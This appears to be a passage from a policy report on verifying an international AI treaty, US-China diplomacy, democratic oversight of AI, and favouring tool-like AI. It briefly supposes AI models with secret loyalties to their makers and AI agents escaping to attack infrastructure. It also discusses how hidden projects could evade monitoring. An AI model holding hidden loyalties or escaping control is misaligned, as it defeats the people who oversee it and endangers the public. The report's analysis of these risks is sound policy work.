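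*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for making decisions, so it is unclear what would happen if China wanted to raise the ceiling and the US thought that was too dangerous. Under MIRI's draft, the rules stay as they are when countries disagree. That works for a halt, but it would let either country block changes to Plan A indefinitely.

To discourage either side from leaving the agreement, Plan A puts China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where the rival could seize them. Each country would destroy its own chips rather than lose them to the other. The same critique points out that this gives each government a way to cripple the other's economy. China might be tempted to use it if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did.

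### Tracking and finding the chips

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to detect forbidden training runs and data centres. Some of these methods need little or no access to the suspected country. No single method is enough, so both plans combine several.

Inspectors would start with the chip factories. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at these companies could record each new chip and track it to a registered data centre. Chip tracking is the most mature part of verification because manufacturers already keep sales records and governments already enforce export controls.

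Records are less reliable for chips that have already been sold. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The AI Futures Project thinks governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, though in *Additional research for Plan A* it acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about secret projects.

The missing 1.5% could matter a great deal, because a country with the equivalent of a million H100s could hide 15,000. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, those chips running together would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 19 hours and could train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about eight months.

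A hidden project would still struggle to win a race. Parrack's estimate for American and Chinese companies implies that research speed rises with the square root of computing power. If so, a project with 1.5% of a country's chips would work at about an eighth of the speed the country could reach with all of them. The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But Plan A would also require companies to publish their algorithms, which a secret project could read.

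The next job is to find and visit the data centres. A hundred thousand H100s draw 70 megawatts before cooling, so they need power lines that satellites can see. A thousand draw only 0.7 megawatts. Scher and colleagues give these estimates for clusters of different sizes:

| Size in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How hard it is to find | Target for registering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
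| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | Probably hard | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Harder still | Year 2 |

A cluster of about 1,000 chips is the most worrying, because it might go undetected and could break the limit in under two weeks. The timetable also conflicts with Article V, which gives members only 120 days to register every cluster, including the smallest.

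Under MIRI's draft agreement, a member that suspected a hidden site could ask for a "challenge inspection". Each country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours and accept up to 20 such visits a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve every visit by consensus, so China or the US could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it, and a similar rule would make MIRI's draft stronger.

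Several critics of Plan A compared its chip tracking to a "global panopticon". Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects that charge. Hardly any private individual would own enough chips to reach MIRI's threshold. The charge is stronger against the draft's plans to monitor scientists.

### Monitoring what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to distinguish running an existing model from training a new one. One method relies on how much data the chips exchange. During training, chips constantly share corrections to the model's weights. For a model with 500 billion weights, one full set of corrections is about a terabyte, which takes more than five minutes to send at 25 gigabits per second. Sending 100,000 rounds of corrections would take about a year. Answers to users contain far less data, so inspectors could install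 slow connections that allow a model to run but make training impractical. Better compression would weaken this method, which is one reason the draft restricts research on training over slow connections.

Inspectors could also ask the operator to list every job and then rerun a random sample to check the list. If 10% of the jobs were false, a sample of 50 would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). If only 1% were false, the chance would fall to 39%. Sampling therefore catches large violations much more reliably than small ones.

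The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) discusses two difficulties with this kind of checking. A country has to reveal a lot to prove it is complying, and it is harder to prove that something did not happen than that it did. To show that a data centre had done no forbidden training, its operator might have to account for everything else the centre had been used for, including military work and customers' private business.

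Monitoring devices built into the chips could verify specific facts without revealing other information, but the technology is immature. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that devices secure enough to use against a government secretly trying to cheat would take two to five years to develop. The estimate in Astral Codex Ten for Plan A's monitoring equipment is one or two years. Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the project's own assessment lists core work on inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. Until the devices are ready, inspectors would have to stay on site, or the owners would have to switch the chips off.

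Inspectors can be least confident of compliance when existing models do AI research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to be a serious problem. Since then, OpenAI's agents have begun to complete many research tasks unaided. Inspectors could confirm that a data centre was running only existing models and still miss that those models were designing a better one. To find out, they would have to examine what the models were working on, which is much more intrusive than measuring network traffic.

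### Interviews and whistleblowers

Human sources could reveal what instruments miss. Scher and colleagues estimated that the leading AI companies had about 5,000 technical staff, only hundreds of whom were critical to frontier development. American and Chinese officials would interview these researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. After the Cold War, an international centre similarly helped Soviet weapons scientists find peaceful jobs so that they would not sell their skills to other countries.

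The draft also offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Suppose each person in a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. With 200 people, the chance of at least one report that year is 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), but with 20 people it is only 18%. A government would also choose loyal staff and watch them closely, which would probably lower these chances. Intelligence agencies already use interviews and asylum, but these methods work least well against a small team looking for a better algorithm. Such a team might also need few chips, so the other methods could easily miss it.

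### What nuclear arms control suggests

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and frontier AI needs advanced chips. These inputs are scarce and physical, so inspectors can count them, and governments that distrust each other can still make an agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with about 1,400 cameras and over 23,000 seals. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking large-scale AI development would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed.

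A nuclear treaty can use the same limits for decades because a bomb still takes a few kilograms of plutonium, as it did in 1945. An AI treaty would have to keep lowering its limits on computing power, because as algorithms improve, AI needs less of it to reach the same capability. Small computing clusters that were once harmless would become dangerous, and those are the hardest to find.

Nuclear history is therefore encouraging for an agreement that lasts several years, but much less so for one that lasts decades. A long agreement would depend on restricting research, where verification is weakest. Plan A is better suited to a temporary agreement, provided people can do enough alignment work before it ends.

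### Where diplomacy stands

Actual diplomacy is far from either plan. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out American export controls on chips. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes mutual mistrust as an obstacle, partly because of accusations that China has stolen AI technology.

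Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up the hotline during Xi's visit to Washington on 23–25 September, according to *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* (Hürriyet Daily News). They also created a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which set the next exchange for November. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

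A hotline could still prevent a disaster. If escaped American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might think Washington had ordered the attack. Washington could quickly call to explain what had happened and help Chinese engineers block the agents. But a hotline doesn't limit what anyone builds. MIRI's six-stage path to safe superintelligence puts secure communication channels in the second stage and a working treaty in the fourth.

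China's public statements on AI risk have been mixed. It described the American call for a slowdown in September as a Cold War tactic. But at the summit, Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). In November, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

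A government can believe that AI is dangerous and still suspect that a rival wants limits in order to stay ahead. An essay makes an official offer to negotiate easier to imagine, but it is not itself an official offer.

The export controls that Bessent left out of the talks would be central to any serious treaty. Under MIRI's draft, the presumption is that members may sell AI chips to each other, so the US would have to give up much of its policy of keeping the best chips from China. That change would give China a strong reason to join, but many American politicians would have a strong reason to refuse it. Either country could still veto sales of chip-making machines.

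On 26 September Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety, which would include smaller countries. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he thinks it is too late to ask for a pause but that new institutions could set safeguards and standards. He also wants common rules for testing, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026).

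In IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026), Balakrishnan calls loss of control "a very real risk" and cites the agreements on climate change and the law of the sea as models for the convention. He doesn't want to halt AI development, and compares AI to a fast car that needs brakes and seat belts.

A framework convention usually begins with general principles and institutions, and countries add binding limits later. This makes the convention easier to join, but the limits can take a long time to arrive. Countries adopted the UN climate convention in 1992 and the first binding targets for cutting emissions in 1997. They moved faster on the ozone layer, adopting a general convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol two years later. Even two years is a long time in AI, so Singapore's proposal would work better alongside a deal between the US and China than as a substitute for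 one.

### Whether anyone could enforce an agreement

Sceptics argue that no inspection system can make a powerful country keep an agreement. Friedman points out that inspectors can show whether a country is complying, but can't give it a reason to keep complying when its leaders or its relative power change. He adds that Plan A still requires trust, because each side must rely on the monitoring equipment and on the other side not to use inspections to spy. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, and the US left a treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating.

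A bigger prize makes enforcement harder because inspectors must catch a larger share of cheating. Catching a little over half was enough in the example of two racing companies. If a country gains *G* by cheating successfully and loses *L* when inspectors catch it, cheating is worthwhile unless the chance of detection is greater than *G* / (*G* + *L*). If a government thinks superintelligence would bring it nine times as much as it could lose, inspectors need to catch more than 90% of all cheating.

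Supporters reply that a government that understood the danger would not see superintelligence as a prize, since the system it built might destroy that government too. Scher and colleagues accept that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. Their plan depends on that changing, and the Qiushi essay is a small sign that it could. But leaders would have to stay worried for as long as the agreement lasted, and after a long period without disasters they might decide that the danger had been exaggerated.

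Supporters also argue that an imperfect agreement would be better than none. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* answers fears of a secret Chinese programme by arguing that AI companies are already running secret projects without any agreement in place. A treaty that missed 1.5% of the chips would still put the other 98.5% under inspection. This reply is convincing as long as the treaty doesn't make countries careless. If the US stopped improving its defences because it trusted the inspectors, a small secret project could do more damage than it could today.

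Enforcement would be easiest against companies and smaller countries, which depend on chips that the US, China and their partners control. It would be hardest between the US and China, because neither could force the other to comply without risking a war. Each would have to rely on the other's fear that cheating would restart the race. That fear could uphold a limit on large training runs for several years, because both sides could detect a major violation and respond. It is much less likely to uphold a ban on research for decades.

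Even a short agreement would need monitoring equipment that doesn't exist yet. Governments could pay to develop it now and test it in a few of their own data centres without committing to a treaty. If they wait until they have signed one, they may have to choose between switching off their chips for a year or more and trusting each other when trust is lowest.

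## Keeping decisions about AI under democratic control

Any limit on AI requires somebody with the power to set it. The heads of about five companies now decide how fast to develop frontier AI and what kind of AI to build. Many critics want elected governments to decide instead, while others fear that governments would abuse the power more than companies do.

Decisions about AI are only partly technical. Suppose an evaluator estimates that a new model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Experts can dispute the estimate, but they have no special authority on whether a 1% risk is worth taking to get new medicines sooner and raise incomes. In Charles Jones's economic models, the answer depends heavily on how people value extra income and extra years of life, and everyone has an equal claim to be heard on those values.

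### Karpf's reply to Amodei

Five days after Amodei called for pacing, Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* to letting the industry police itself. Karpf, who teaches media and public affairs at George Washington University, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and believes Amodei is sincere. But he thinks that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. He notes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

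Karpf's best argument is about embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the law requires it. Pay is also a problem, since Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who does similar work alongside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply for a job there, and is unlikely to write a harsh report beforehand. If evaluators earn as much as the staff, the money will probably come from funders who are heavily invested in the company. Karpf compares this to Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, failed to stop its accounting fraud.

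Karpf is less fair about Amodei's wider position. In June Amodei had already asked for the government to have the power to block unsafe models, and by November he wanted the law to require every frontier company to admit evaluators. Such a law would answer Karpf's objection about legal force but not the one about pay. A regulator could solve the pay problem fairly cheaply. Fifty evaluators at $400,000 each would cost $20 million a year, or 1% of a $2 billion training run, and the regulator could charge the companies a fee to cover it. It could also bar evaluators, for two or three years, from joining a company they had inspected.

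Karpf also cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), who says the commission could do much more to hold AI companies responsible for harm. Such enforcement needs no new law, but it works mainly after the harm is done and depends on who runs the commission. Trump dismissed both of its Democratic members in March 2025.

### The danger of state control

A government already has police, soldiers and prisons. If it also controlled the most capable AI, its leaders might no longer need the officials and soldiers who can now refuse illegal orders. Amodei worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. He cites the East India Company, which acquired many of the powers of a state, as a warning about companies.

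State control might not slow development either. A defence ministry that wants better weapons has reason to hurry, and secrecy would make it harder to object. *Keep the Future Human* predicts that governments will surely obtain powerful AI for military or surveillance use. It also argues that no existing institution could develop AGI without inviting attack, because rivals would fear the AGI whether or not its owners could control it.

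An agency that approves frontier AI models should not also build them, buy them or have the job of helping the industry grow, which rules out the Pentagon. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest. Congress gave it control of nuclear technology in 1946 so that a civilian body, not the army, would be in charge. But the commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics thought it was too lenient with the industry it was supposed to help. Congress split it up in 1974.

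Dividing power over AI development would be safer than letting one person decide. An agency could stop a dangerous model, a court could overrule the agency, and a legislature could decide how far development should go. Decisions would take longer, and lobbyists would have more places to block a rule. These drawbacks matter in an emergency, so the agency would still need the power to order a short halt by itself.

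### A vote before the next level

Requiring legislative approval would prevent a company or a president from taking an irreversible step without a public vote. Congress could forbid development above a certain level of capability or training compute until it voted to allow it. It could vote on each new level and leave an agency to check individual models. Voting on every model would be impractical, because five developers that each released a model every two months would require 30 votes a year.

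The most important detail is what happens if Congress does nothing. Under the Atomic Energy Act, many agreements to share nuclear technology with other countries take effect after a waiting period unless Congress passes a resolution against them. The president can veto that resolution, so opponents may need two-thirds of both houses. A similar rule for AI would stop very little. If development instead needed a vote in favour, deadlock in Congress would amount to a ban. Supporters of a slowdown prefer to require that vote, but opponents can fairly object that a minority could use it to block AI that most people want.

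### Weapons, surveillance and legal advice

Amodei fears that a fully automated drone army would carry out illegal orders that professional soldiers would be more likely to refuse. He wants courts, legislation and senior human overseers to constrain autonomous weapons, especially the systems that coordinate them. A legal panel or the courts might control an off switch, or developers might train the weapons to seek out and obey legitimate authority. The switch would help only if a judge could use it within minutes and the commander could not disconnect it. It would also be an obvious target for enemy hackers.

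Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons within the US, ideally including their use by the police, but he thinks democracies may need them against foreign attackers. However, a drone built for a foreign war can also be used at home. A president who was prepared to break the law against using soldiers at home might also break this ban, so it needs something like the off switch to enforce it.

Amodei also wants to stop the government from buying data such as people's location histories from commercial brokers for bulk analysis. American police normally need a warrant to get someone's location history from a phone company, but government agencies have bought similar data from brokers without one. Until recently, the amount of work needed to analyze the data gave people some protection. Spending an hour on each of 340 million Americans would take analysts 170,000 years of full-time work. If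 AI read 100,000 tokens about each person at $1 per million tokens, it would cost $34 million.

He also proposes that anyone facing government legal or regulatory action should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. Otherwise, officials could produce arguments faster than a citizen's lawyer could read them. The proposal conflicts with rules that restrict the strongest models to approved users, although a court could probably provide supervised access to one without handing over the weights.

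### Boards, whistleblowers and secret loyalties

Independent boards are meant to prevent one leader from ignoring a danger. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body designed to hold the company to its mission, and Amodei wants the industry to explore stronger arrangements. The best-known test of a company board is discouraging, because OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and he was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

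A public board, such as the 10-person one Trump has considered, could have the same weakness if one politician controlled it. The Straits Times reports that people who run or invest in AI companies made some of the biggest personal donations in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a committee supporting Trump. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million. This doesn't show that the donations bought anything, but few people would trust a safety board whose members Trump alone could choose and dismiss. Congress could reduce the problem by dividing up the power to appoint members, giving them fixed terms and letting the board publish its findings without needing permission.

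Boards and regulators often depend on employees to tell them what a company has not disclosed. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Whistleblower laws can make such agreements unenforceable and protect people from dismissal if they report a danger. California's SB 53 includes protections of this kind. Employees of a secret government project could go to prison for talking to a newspaper, so they would need a legal right to take their concerns to a congressional committee.

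A model's secret loyalty to its maker's leaders is harder to report because perhaps only two or three people know about it. Ordinary tests would probably miss it, so the best safeguard is to control the training process. A company could keep a permanent record of every change to the training data and require two people from different teams to approve each one, and outside evaluators could inspect the record. Governments could also avoid relying on a single supplier. If an army got a third of its AI from each of three independent companies, a secret loyalty in one company's model would affect at most a third of the army's AI.

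### What the public wants

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. The share was 63% in February (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In a late-September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, 64% thought development was too fast and only 8% thought it was too slow (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

Support for slowing down depends more on the question asked. Recent examples are Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026), Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in Lange's *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (2026).

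| Poll | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just Capital, August 2026 | Americans | Whether they support pausing or slowing AI so that each model release could be evaluated more carefully | 72% support it |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 17–20 September 2026 | 1,277 US adults, online | Whether slowing AI development would be a good or a bad thing | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac University, 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 US adults | Which of four options for the pace of development comes closest to their view | 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

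The Reuters/Ipsos figure looks much lower, mainly because about a third of respondents were unsure or didn't answer. Among those who chose a side, 81% said slowing would be good (55 / 68). Just Capital also gave a reason for the slowdown in its question, which probably raised support. Mentioning delays to medical treatments would probably have lowered it.

The polls are better evidence of public support for slowing AI development than for banning it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Foreign competition doesn't seem to change many minds. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought it was more important for the US to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of other countries, while 23% thought the opposite. However, Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports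 that 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents agreed that staying ahead of China was important, which means many people want both.

People are much less sure who should be in charge. Most distrust the companies. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, and in Quinnipiac's, 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. In a May CBS News poll (2026), 78% thought AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power. But Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* found that 63% of voters also lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, and Labow reports that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle it well.

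A citizens' assembly gives a more considered view than a poll answered in seconds, because a randomly chosen group hears evidence from several sides over a number of weekends before it votes. In Ireland, 99 citizens considered abortion this way in 2016 and 2017. They recommended changing a law that had divided politicians for decades, and in 2018, 66% of voters approved removing the constitutional ban. An assembly on AI could consider how much risk is acceptable, or whether anyone should build superintelligence. It would help prevent companies or a few enthusiasts from speaking for the public. Ireland took about a year and a half from the first meeting to the referendum, so an assembly would be far too slow to judge individual models.

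### Political spending by the industry

Companies also try to influence who makes the decisions. In the US they can fund super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two networks that together accounted for most of the AI industry's spending in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and the Brockmans. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

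Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest fight over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, or 42% of what the two networks spent on primaries. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

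The money achieved little in the general election. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, its largest sum in a competitive race, on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. Her opponent had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that candidates backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs won the safe races, but most of the super PACs' money in competitive races went to losing candidates.

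The spending may still matter. A politician in a safe seat may be grateful for a donation, and a state legislator who saw what happened to Bores may hesitate to sponsor an AI law. Public First's spending is also awkward for supporters of regulation, because voters who wanted stricter rules were hearing partly from people those rules would cover. Anthropic told the nonprofit linked to Public First not to spend the company's donations on elections, but Amodei personally gave the network $1 million.

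### Steering towards tools

Governments can also influence which AI systems companies build. Aguirre wants them to favour tools that people control, rather than systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would do this mainly through liability, by treating building or running a system with all three traits as an abnormally dangerous activity, as American law treats blasting with explosives. Developers would have to pay for any harm, even if they had been careful. Where several companies were responsible, a victim could recover the whole amount from any one of them. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence. Developers of narrower or weaker systems would face only the ordinary rules, under which a victim has to prove fault.

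He would add licensing rules that become stricter as a system gains more of the three traits. A "safety case" is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is below an agreed limit.

| Kind of system | Before training | Before use |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three traits | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
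| Strong in two | Registration | Safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety plan | Much stricter safety case, including an off switch that nobody can remove |
| Trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP | Banned until countries agree to lift the limit | Banned |

Under these rules, a program that predicts protein structures would need little paperwork, while a general agent that runs a business unsupervised would need a lot. Cases in between are harder. For example, a company could sell a general model without tools, register it in the third tier and leave customers to turn it into an agent. The rules would have to treat those customers as developers of new systems, and regulators would have trouble finding them all.

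Bengio proposes a more radical change in the technology. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues describe a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world but would have no goals of its own and would not act. One part would generate theories to explain the available data. Another would answer questions by weighing all the plausible theories, and would give a probability with each answer.

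The Scientist AI could also act as a check on ordinary agents. Suppose an agent proposes an action, and the Scientist AI has two theories about what would happen. One has a 70% chance of being right and implies a 0.1% risk of serious harm. The other has a 30% chance and implies a 10% risk. The combined risk is about 3.1% (0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 10%), so a rule against risks above 1% would block the action. The same rule would allow the action if the system used only the more likely theory.

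Someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would most likely achieve a goal and having ordinary software carry out each answer. Bengio's design might prevent a model from developing dangerous goals of its own, but people could still use the model to pursue dangerous goals. It would therefore need secure weights and limits on who could use it.

### Whether anyone would buy the tools

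The market currently favours agents. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would beat tools commercially because having a person approve every step is slow and expensive. Experience in 2026 mostly supports him. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep their best coding agents, and those agents would lose much of their usefulness if they had to stop for approval before each command.

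Liability could change which AI system a business chooses. Suppose an agent saves a business $100,000 a year and a tool that does the same job under supervision saves $70,000. If insurance costs $40,000 for the agent and $5,000 for the tool, the business gains $60,000 from the agent and $65,000 from the tool, so it will choose the tool. This depends on whether insurers can estimate the risk. They could do so for deleted files and botched orders, which happen often, but they have no record of AI catastrophes, and no insurer could pay for one.

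Tools would probably sell best where customers already need a person to take responsibility, as in medicine and law. They would have much more trouble competing in programming and AI research, where agents save the most time and are hardest to supervise. Critics also worry most about these uses, so a government that wanted programmers and AI researchers to choose tools would probably need Aguirre's licensing rules as well as liability. It could apply the same rules to foreign companies that sell AI in its market, but it could not make a foreign army choose the safer product.
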